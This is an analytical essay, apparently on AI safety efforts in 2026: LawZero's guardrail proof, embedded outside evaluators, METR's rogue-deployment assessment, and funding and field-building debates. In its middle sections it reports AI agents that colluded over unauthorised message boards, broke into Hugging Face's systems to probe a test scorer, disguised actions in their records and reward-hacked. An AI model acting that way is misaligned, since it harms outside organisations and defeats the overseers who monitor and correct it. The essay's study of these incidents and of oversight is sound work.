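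The 2026 paper's main safety argument concerns hidden goals that might develop during training. Developers would train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happened after it gave an answer. They could not even choose between saved versions on the basis of their results in use. Bengio and colleagues then prove an upper limit on the chance of getting a dangerous predictor:

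chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they imagine a large collection of randomly generated predictors and group them by how far they are from the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

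These numbers are illustrative. The paper gives reasons to expect R and C to be small, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions behind them. R should be small, it argues, because serious harm would require many mistakes that fit together. Suppose a plan succeeds only if the guardrail misses ten dangerous steps, and it has a 10% chance of missing each one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of missing all ten is one in ten billion. But if one gap in the data could cause all ten mistakes, the chance might still be 10%.

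The theorem does not cover that gap. It compares the predictor with the best conclusion anyone could draw from the available data, so a danger that the data do not reveal can pass the guardrail even if the predictor is honest. This seriously limits the guardrail, because a capable agent may find kinds of attack that nobody has recorded. The paper also excludes deliberate misuse, questions designed to trick the system, and the safety of agents built on top of it, so even a correct proof would cover only part of the risk from a working product.

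### Why would a laboratory adopt it?

Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports Bengio's view that most leading laboratories still favour autonomous agents because they promise quick profits and lower costs. A separate guardrail would roughly double the cost of running an agent if checking an action takes as much computing as choosing it. False alarms could be worse than the added cost. If the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, independently of each other, it will interrupt about 87% of tasks that take 200 actions, and customers would soon ask for a looser limit.

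The ban on using results to choose between versions could also put laboratories off, because companies want to keep the version that customers prefer. A laboratory that adopted LawZero's full method for its main model would have to give up RLHF and some of the other feedback it uses to improve its products. Using Scientist AI only as a guardrail would require fewer changes, since the laboratory could keep its existing agents.

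LawZero's best commercial argument is probably that its method might prevent reward hacking. Customers don't want an agent that cheats on their work and hides it, and METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the problem is still serious. If the method prevented cheating without making models much less useful, laboratories might adopt it even if no new rules required them to. Bengio's move towards shorter-term goals therefore makes sense as a way to win adoption, as well as a response to having less time.

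Commercial demand would do less to prevent rare catastrophes. A customer can notice when an agent fakes a test result, but may never see a danger that arises once in a million tasks and mainly threatens other people. Bengio says that his technical work needs strong governance alongside it. The 2025 paper suggests that a safer way to get AI's benefits could also make international rules easier to agree on, because countries would have less to give up. Without such rules, the least careful laboratories, which most need the guardrail, might adopt it later than others.

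### Evidence that LawZero has made a difference

A good early test would compare Scientist AI with an ordinary model trained on the same data with the same amount of computing. Both would act as guardrails for the same agents, including some trying to hide what they were doing. If each blocked 1% of harmless actions, but Scientist AI caught 95 of 100 harmful ones and the ordinary model caught 80, that would be strong evidence that the design reduces risk without making the agents less useful. If Scientist AI caught more only because it blocked more of everything, a laboratory could get the same result by lowering the threshold at which its own guardrail blocks an action. To support LawZero's larger claim, the test would also have to compare how well the two models answer scientific questions.

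Adoption by a laboratory would be stronger evidence, provided the guardrail could stop actions in a product people use. A research partnership or a donation of chips shows interest but does not make any agent safer. LawZero's counterfactual impact would depend on how soon the laboratory would have built an equally good guardrail itself.

LawZero could also influence laboratories through a regulatory standard, even if none of them used its software. A regulator might require companies to have an independent model estimate the risk of an agent's actions, and limit the share of harmful actions that the model may miss. Laboratories could meet the requirement with their own designs. LawZero would deserve credit if its experiments had shown the regulator that a stricter limit was achievable.

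## Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

LawZero wants to change what the laboratories build, while other outside organisations test the laboratories' models and check their safety claims. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some of these evaluators places in their offices. An evaluator with good access might find a danger that a company has missed and persuade it to slow down, but one with poor access might only make the company look safer than it is.

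### What access means

Until recently, most outside evaluators saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) identifies three problems with this. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and some of the worst accidents could happen then. The risk also depends on company procedures that testing the model can't reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every use of it. Finally, the model may recognise that it is being tested.

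Some evaluators did get access earlier. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. It named the British and American government institutes, METR and Apollo Research among its partners.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was a fairly generous arrangement of this older kind. OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a version without its usual restrictions, along with the model's raw reasoning, and told METR about misbehaviour inside the company. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the review. Even so, METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation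 as formal oversight.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR (2025) planned to assess whole companies instead of single models. It tried this in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whether the companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. They could not have made it very hard to detect or shut down, but METR expected this to change substantially within months.

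The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was a better arrangement than the later one for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they could remove private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material mattered a great deal to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

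Any company could also withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. If a fifth company had taken part and withdrawn after a bad result, readers would have seen the same report about the other four. METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced these terms. Stricter terms might have attracted fewer companies, but the findings about those that stayed would have been more informative.

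### The Hugging Face investigation

In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a hacking test began communicating, and hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for ways to cheat. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

OpenAI then let two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigate the agents' behaviour. The three spent six days at OpenAI and published a joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR accepted free credits but no fee, as it usually does, and the team used about $400,000 worth.

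The investigators received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. The later visits helped the team interpret the data. On the third, for example, they learned that a word appearing throughout the messages was the name of an agent. They had assumed it referred to a phase of a project.

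The limits on the investigation were severe:

- The team could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had withdrawn the model from its own researchers too.
- The agreement covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
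- The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report.

The team also had far too much material to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents involved. The analysis contained errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

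They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many realised the attack was outside their task but wanted to help the other agents. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, not to steal answers. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

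Agents had successfully disguised actions in about 7% of the records. All the examples the team found were small experiments, but they are worrying for any safety plan that relies on reading such records. The agents were apparently trying to fool an automatic scorer, and the same methods might fool a human investigator.

OpenAI investigated the causes itself. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training then reinforced it. Impossible tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

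The investigators' remit did not include checking OpenAI's explanation. METR had argued in July that a full investigation should trace bad behaviour to its origins in training and assess whether the proposed remedies would address those origins. The Decoder reports that METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It has moved risky work into more isolated systems and tightened controls on internet access. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting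 its main safety document.

The monitoring is probably the most important of these changes. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations where the attack began. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI would have done without METR and Redwood. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, and the joint report did not come out until 26 August. The investigators had given OpenAI private drafts by then, so they may have had some influence. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the incident itself and to early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might be extremely good at hacking.

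OpenAI had also failed to act on information it already had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings. In late May, one internal team had seen an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand the significance of this. METR had also published its general warning about rogue deployments in May. An outside evaluator who had seen the message board might have achieved no more than OpenAI's staff, unless the evaluator could reach someone with the authority to stop the tests.

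### Have outside findings delayed a release?

It is hard to find a release that a laboratory delayed or restricted because of an outside evaluator's findings. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself, so its test gave OpenAI no reason to wait. METR has, however, influenced how OpenAI tests its models. In a 2025 review, it recommended changes to OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss, an open-weight model, and it describes how OpenAI followed up. Better experiments could reveal a reason to delay a release, but they would not by themselves delay it.

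The best-known restrictions of 2026 mostly followed evidence from inside the laboratories. OpenAI assessed Astra's hacking ability itself, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. These decisions show that a laboratory will sometimes accept a costly delay, but they are not evidence that outside testing works. An outside group could still deserve some credit if the laboratory used a method the group had developed.

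The British government pays for the UK AI Security Institute, which gives it an advantage over the non-profits. Some of its findings also concern more than one laboratory. METR's investigators cite its report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber tests as evidence that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also improvised message boards. If only OpenAI's agents had done this, the cause might have been something peculiar to OpenAI's training. Similar behaviour elsewhere suggests that other laboratories need to check for it, whatever they decide about their next release.

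But public funding doesn't guarantee good tests or the power to act on the results. In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* criticised how governments evaluated new models.

### The embedded evaluators

In a September essay on pacing AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

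Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team this kind of access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

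Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans an intermediate level, with less access than METR has but similar rights to publish.

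The agreement with METR may be the best evidence so far that outside evaluators can change a laboratory's conduct. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed terms that included private interviews with staff and clear statements about redactions. Public pressure after the summer's incidents probably helped too.

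OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four partners.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring may follow | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
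| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |

These projects cover some of what the Hugging Face investigators had to leave out. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research plans to study whether training itself encourages models to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the tests OpenAI relies on to decide whether a model is well behaved, which matters because a good score on a poor test is little evidence of good behaviour.

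The evaluators still have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

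Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms did not meet Altman's promise.

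Employees may be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputed this. Either way, the dismissals could discourage the informal conversations in which evaluators learn what to look for.

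Goodfire's project raises the question of capability spillovers most directly. Its researchers will help OpenAI debug training runs, and a method that finds the cause of deception might also find the cause of poor performance. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. METR and Apollo might also notice problems that OpenAI would want to fix for commercial reasons, but their visits are not meant to improve training.

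### Too few people and too little money

The team at Anthropic makes up about a fifth of METR's staff. If METR placed six people in each of the four companies it assessed in the spring, it would have about six left to run the organisation, study public models and investigate incidents. It is already investigating cases in which Anthropic's models reached outside organisations' systems during tests.

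"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He compared the six evaluators with the much larger teams of examiners inside big banks, and warned that the six would spend most of their time keeping up with documents.

Hiring more people is difficult because METR needs researchers who understand frontier training, and the laboratories want them too. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. The rule is sensible, but it means METR can't offer one of the main financial attractions of working at a laboratory.

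Larger firms could supply more staff, but they often have other business with the laboratories. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture for its evaluation work, whereas the non-profits in Anthropic's pilots would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody with significant commercial ties to a laboratory should be an embedded evaluator there.

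### Does outside testing give the laboratories cover?

Critics of these arrangements worry that evaluators make continued racing look responsible. According to NDTV's report, the companies present outside evaluators as a way to advance AI safely without slowing it down. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that one aim of inviting outside experts is to build trust in its evaluations and safeguards. If evaluators can't stop a release, a laboratory may gain that trust while giving up very little.

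The danger is greatest when people can't tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden problem. If an evaluator would find the problem half the time, a clean report should reduce the estimate to about 11%. If the evaluator saw so little that it would find the problem only 10% of the time, a clean report should reduce the estimate only to about 18%. An official who treats the second report like the first will underestimate the risk.

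Evaluators reply that refusing access would leave the public with only the companies' own accounts. The Hugging Face case supports this argument. OpenAI's summary of its own investigation omitted the fact that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The public learned these figures from METR and Redwood. METR also argues that only people with deep access to a company's systems can check whether a better-behaved model has merely learned to avoid detection.

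A boycott by the best evaluators would probably not stop a release, because the laboratory could publish only its own tests or hire a less demanding firm. Here, the argument that someone else would do the work anyway favours taking part, since the replacement would probably be worse at finding problems.

The reply justifies taking part only if the terms let readers judge what the evaluator could see. METR's right to challenge Anthropic's redactions in public meets this condition fairly well, but the silent exits in its spring assessment did not. Evaluators can also refuse bad terms, and they have more bargaining power now that Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised to let them in.

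### Audits required by law

A company's promise gives evaluators some bargaining power, but the company can withdraw it. The accord the laboratories signed at the White House in September commits them to independent auditors or evaluators, but it is also voluntary. State legislators have taken up the issue in Illinois (SB 315) and California (AB 1405).

A legal duty could prevent a laboratory from withdrawing from an audit without saying so or choosing only the questions it wants answered, but it would not by itself produce more qualified auditors. If every laboratory needed an audit next year, many would probably turn to large consultancies, including some they already do business with. A good law would therefore restrict commercial ties and give auditors a right to documents and private interviews. It would also specify what happens when an audit finds a serious danger, because if auditors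 can only publish a report, the company still decides whether to release the model.

States can also act after something goes wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general claimed the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI chose the scope of the seven questions with METR and Redwood in July, but a court can order it to produce evidence it would rather keep private.

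## Where people, money and attention go

Outside evaluators, toolmakers and campaigners need skilled staff, donations and public attention. According to the diversion argument, they take these from more important uses. The argument combines three claims: that outside projects absorb scarce researchers and money, that they create an impression of progress which eases the pressure on laboratories, and that disputes over how small organisations indirectly affect the speed of AI distract people from the companies that affect it far more. These claims need separate answers, because a project could be a good use of money and still make a laboratory look safer than it is.

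### Is the supply of people and money fixed?

Asya Bergal, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving, argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that deliberate effort can greatly increase the number of safety researchers. If she is right, new projects don't have to take all their staff from existing ones. Her team pays for courses, fellowships, university groups and events, and gave away over $150 million in 2025. In 2023 it asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Without prompting, 60% put something her team was funding among their top four influences. University groups were the most common, at 25%.

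Bergal warns that the sample was not representative. Her team found some of the respondents through the programmes it was assessing, and respondents knew who was asking. The survey also can't show how many respondents would have joined the field anyway. One of her colleagues says he would probably have ended up in AI governance regardless, but a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. If a programme brings someone into a 30-year career two years early, it has added two years of work, not 30. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours attributes part of the field's growth to the rise of language models, but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without such programmes.

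In the short run, programmes do compete with research. Bergal thinks many recent hires at Apollo, METR, Redwood and Anthropic's safety teams would do more good by starting organisations that recruit and train others. Each person who took her advice would leave a vacancy. But she has often seen recruits begin useful work within a year. If running a programme takes one researcher a year of work and brings in two equally good people who would not otherwise have joined the field, those two make up for the lost year in their first six months of work.

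Money is probably becoming less scarce. A commenter on Bergal's post expected a large increase in donations from Anthropic shareholders, leaving a shortage of good projects to fund. Donations to outside groups also take little from the laboratories' safety teams, which the companies fund themselves. Outside programmes supply those teams with staff, and Bergal's examples include researchers now at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio seems to think the laboratories have too many of the field's people. Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, reports that Bengio has written an open letter asking workers at frontier companies to consider leaving.

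### MATS and the value of another safety researcher

MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers. It directs tens of millions of dollars to research each year, but admits in a job advertisement for an Impact Analyst that its understanding of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be". Apollo's founder says his organisation would not exist without MATS.

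One worry about MATS is that some of its graduates will go on to advance AI capabilities. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, responded in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023). He thought most fellows would have worked in AI anyway, because they were already graduate students in machine learning or related subjects. MATS also tried to deter people who were not motivated by safety, by paying much less than an industry internship and asking applicants hard questions about AI safety. Kidd valued an additional typical safety researcher as much as 5–10 typical capability researchers, because safety had more easy problems left and many capability researchers worked on harmless things such as image generation.

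Someone from MATS gave a much higher figure in a comment on Bergal's post, guessing that one new safety researcher offsets about 100 new capability researchers, though 10 "isn't crazy". The commenter did not explain how they arrived at this guess. They also reported that MATS alumni hold about eight safety jobs for every capability job.

The ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs may have fallen. In an earlier survey cited by another commenter, 49% of alumni had jobs or internships in safety and 1.4% in capabilities, a ratio of 35 to 1. But the 1.4% seems to have been a single person, and the two figures may be based on different definitions. Jobs can also be hard to classify. One graduate described their work at Anthropic as "alignment and pretraining", and pretraining is the stage that gives a model most of its abilities.

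MATS's 2025 alumni survey does not resolve this. Its 123 respondents chose to take part, and its categories overlap. Of 18 people from one cohort, 94% counted as working at a safety organisation and 100% at a frontier laboratory. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 alumni mentioned better research skills and 30 mentioned a stronger CV, which also helps with applications for capability jobs.

Even so, a ratio of eight to one leaves a lot of room for error. Among 90 alumni, that ratio would put 80 in safety and 10 in capabilities. If each safety researcher offsets 10 capabilities researchers, the 80 offset 800, which is 80 times as many as the 10 that MATS produced. One commenter objected that some safety work speeds up AI by making today's models more reliable, without helping anyone control much stronger systems. If half of the 80 safety jobs counted as capabilities work for this reason, the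 benefit would still be eight times the harm.

### If one graduate founds a laboratory

That calculation assumes that all 10 capability researchers are typical. Suppose instead that one of them founds a laboratory and speeds up AI as much as 500 typical researchers would. The 10 then do as much harm as 509 typical researchers. The table shows the benefit from the 80 safety researchers divided by the harm from the 10, so a figure below 1 means the programme does net harm.

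| Capability researchers offset by one safety researcher | No founder | Founder counts as 500 | Founder counts as 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 80 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 800 | 16 | 8 |

A single founder can therefore cancel the work of 80 safety researchers if the exchange rate is near 10, but not if it is near 100. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and MATS's guess changed by a factor of at least 10 in three years.

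The founder's weight should also exclude what would have happened anyway. If there was a 90% chance that someone else would have started an equally fast laboratory, the weight falls from 500 to 50, and the benefit at an exchange rate of 10 rises back to about 14 times the harm. Some safety graduates are exceptional too. Apollo's founder, for example, has built an organisation that now tests OpenAI's models from inside its offices, so counting him as one typical researcher understates what MATS achieved.

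For MATS, the chance that a graduate starts a laboratory matters more than whether two or three others join a pretraining team. One commenter on Bergal's post suggested judging programmes by whether they send people to places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, or to places that reward helping the public understand what is going on. A job on a laboratory's safety team would look doubtful by this standard, though MATS would count it as a success.

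### Did the safety community create the laboratories?

This may already have happened on a larger scale. In the same discussion, a commenter said that, "loosely construed", DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of efforts to get people working on catastrophic risks. The commenter thought these efforts had probably done much more harm than good so far if those foundings count, but found it unclear whether they should. Critics say that people worried about AI made introductions for DeepMind's founders, encouraged the founding of OpenAI and got future lab leaders interested in AGI. The connection is closest for Anthropic, whose founders included safety researchers. The safety community supplied DeepMind and OpenAI with ideas and contacts that their founders might have found elsewhere.

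If the three foundings together brought powerful AI forward by just one year, that would be about 90 times the roughly four days Christiano attributed to his own early work, and more than three times Habryka's highest estimate for ChatGPT. Christiano's formula for spillovers leaves this out because it covers safety researchers' research, not the companies some of them start. An estimate of the safety community's whole effect on speed has to add the foundings separately, and they could easily outweigh everything else.

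One reply is that anyone who blames the safety community for the laboratories must also credit it with everything else that came from the same efforts, including most of the people who now study the danger. A commenter who took this view thought that without those efforts the world would have faced the same risks with less understanding and less time for useful preparation. This is only partly convincing, because the research and the laboratories resulted from separate decisions, even though they came from the same movement. A donor in 2015 could have paid for safety research without helping to start a company.

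Another reply is that the effect is in the past. When few machine-learning researchers took AGI seriously, a large share of those who did were worried about it, so persuading one more talented person could matter a great deal. Now that many companies and investors take AGI seriously, a new recruit to AI safety does little to spread the idea. Critics answer that most researchers adopted the idea only once it became respectable, and that people who think for themselves about advanced AI still show the rest what to pursue next. They cite Anthropic, whose staff took the prospect of AI improving itself more seriously than their rivals did, which may have helped the company catch up from far behind.

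That advantage has probably shrunk. OpenAI now has a public target date for an automated AI researcher, so the idea of AI improving itself can spread without the safety community's help. This argument is weaker for founders, because starting a company takes people with unusual skills, and safety-linked organisations still employ some of them.

### Mechanize

Three such people came from Epoch AI, which made the FrontierMath problems. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil announced their company, Mechanize, in April 2025, when Barnett had already left Epoch. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said that it would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data with the aim of automating the whole economy. Agents would practise in these workplaces through reinforcement learning until they could handle long tasks, work with others and cope with interruptions. The founders noted that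 American workers together earn about $18 trillion a year. They began with software development, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*.

The speed-up was deliberate rather than a spillover in the usual sense, as the founders expected full automation to bring great abundance and wanted it "as soon as possible". Fortune reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Someone else wrote that the announcement seemed to confirm that Epoch's research had been contributing directly to frontier capability work. The announcement does not show this, because it describes where three people went, not how laboratories used Epoch's publications. OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems is better evidence of a direct contribution.

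However, Epoch had given its staff experience in writing hard, automatically scored tests, which is also useful for building training environments. Mechanize's effect on speed is probably still small, because it is one of many suppliers in an already large market. Suppose its products made frontier progress 1% faster, but other suppliers would have provided nine-tenths of that gain anyway. Mechanize would then bring powerful AI forward by about a third of a day for each year it operated.

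MATS's applicant screening might not prevent a case like this, because people can change their minds after they join, or care about AI for reasons their employer does not share. An organisation has more control over what departing staff take with them. According to Fortune, Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay at Epoch for about a month after they announced Mechanize. A measurement group could end an employee's access to private data and unpublished problems on the day they announce a company that could use them.

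### Does outside work ease the pressure?

Critics of embedded evaluators fear that having them shields laboratories from criticism, and the diversion argument applies this worry to the whole field. A legislator who hears that over a thousand people work on AI safety may conclude that the problem is being handled. One commenter on Bergal's post complained that people attach the names of promising research directions to something else to attract staff or investment, or to fend off political attacks. A laboratory could do this with the misleading safety benchmarks described earlier.

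The number of safety workers more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, yet calls for a pause increased in 2026. If outside projects greatly reduced the pressure on laboratories, that pressure should have fallen as the field grew. The laboratories' own accidents contributed more to the increase than any charity did, and the pressure might have risen further without reassuring research. But METR and Redwood also gave OpenAI's critics some of their best evidence about the Hugging Face attack.

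The field may reduce pressure more through the advice it gives than through its projects. Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI says in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that some people warned his group of the risks of campaigning openly about extinction and recommended "current issues" instead. ControlAI went ahead and, in just over a year, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, 112 of whom supported its campaign on superintelligence and binding regulation. Adding a name to a campaign commits a politician to little, so this is weak evidence about future laws, but it suggests that the people who advised caution underestimated how many politicians would listen.

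### Small spillovers and large companies

People who work on AI safety often argue about whether groups like METR and Epoch speed up AI. If 1,100 people each spent 1% of their working time on these disputes, that would equal the work of 11 full-time employees. The Midas Project, which monitors the AI labs themselves, had one employee in 2025.

The usual defence of criticising small charities rather than laboratories is that a critic can persuade a charity but not a laboratory. Suppose that a laboratory's decision could move the date of dangerous AI by 100 days, and a charity's by one day. An argument with a 50% chance of changing the charity's decision saves half a day on average. An argument aimed at the laboratory saves more than that if its chance of success is above 0.5%. A letter from a stranger probably has a smaller chance, but a campaign that gets a regulator involved may have a larger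 one.

Some scrutiny of small groups is still worthwhile because a few of them may produce a founder or a method as important as RLHF. But the diversion argument is usually right about attention. A one-day effect deserves an internal review by the group concerned rather than months of public debate among people who could be studying the companies.

### The Midas Project and OpenAI's restructuring

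OpenAI began as a charity, and the charity controlled the company that sells its models. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed separating the two. The company would run the business, and the charity would become a minority shareholder that funded causes such as health and education.

Several groups opposed OpenAI's restructuring plan, with different aims. On 9 April 2025 one coalition asked California's attorney general to halt the restructuring and move the charity's assets to independent non-profits (*Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI*, 2025). Later that month Not For Private Gain (2025), a group of lawyers, AI experts and former OpenAI staff, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to oppose the transfer of control over AGI to a business. The letter had more than 30 signatories, nine of whom had worked at OpenAI (Goldman, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California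 AG*, 2025).

The Midas Project concentrated on collecting evidence and asking for transparency. In June it and another watchdog, The Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a 50-page report that the latter announced in a press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The report covered OpenAI's restructuring, the chief executive's integrity, conflicts of interest and safety. In it, the two groups objected that OpenAI was dropping a rule that had capped investors' profits at 100 times their investment, with the rest meant for humanity. The Midas Project also organised an open letter asking OpenAI to explain its plans, which gained more than 10,000 signatures, according to an extract from a Verge article on Briefly.

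OpenAI completed a different restructuring on 28 October. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares it with the earlier versions.

| | Before | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the charity control the company? | Yes, including its management | No | It appoints the directors and controls safety and security decisions |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
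| Does the charity govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the charity get profits above a cap? | Yes | No | No |
| Charity's share of the company | About 2% | About 9–19%, from press reports | 26%, with more if the company's value rises enough |

This was a substantial gain for safety compared with the December plan, but a loss compared with the original structure. The charity's safety committee can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). But Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* called the end of the profit caps an "enormous loss", because the caps might eventually have brought the charity trillions of dollars. On 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* podcast, Tyler Whitmer, who had campaigned against the plan, called the result "a bad deal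 compared to what OpenAI should have been".

### How much credit do the campaigners deserve?

*The OpenAI Files* can't have caused the biggest change, because it appeared six weeks after OpenAI announced, on 5 May 2025, that the charity would keep control. The April petition and letter came early enough to affect that decision. But Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun her review in October 2024, in response to news of the plan. Her office says that OpenAI changed course after she and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta, pressed it to. In a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) also credited talks with the two offices, along with advice from civic leaders. It accused its most powerful critics of spreading a false story for commercial gain, so it had little reason to acknowledge any influence they had.

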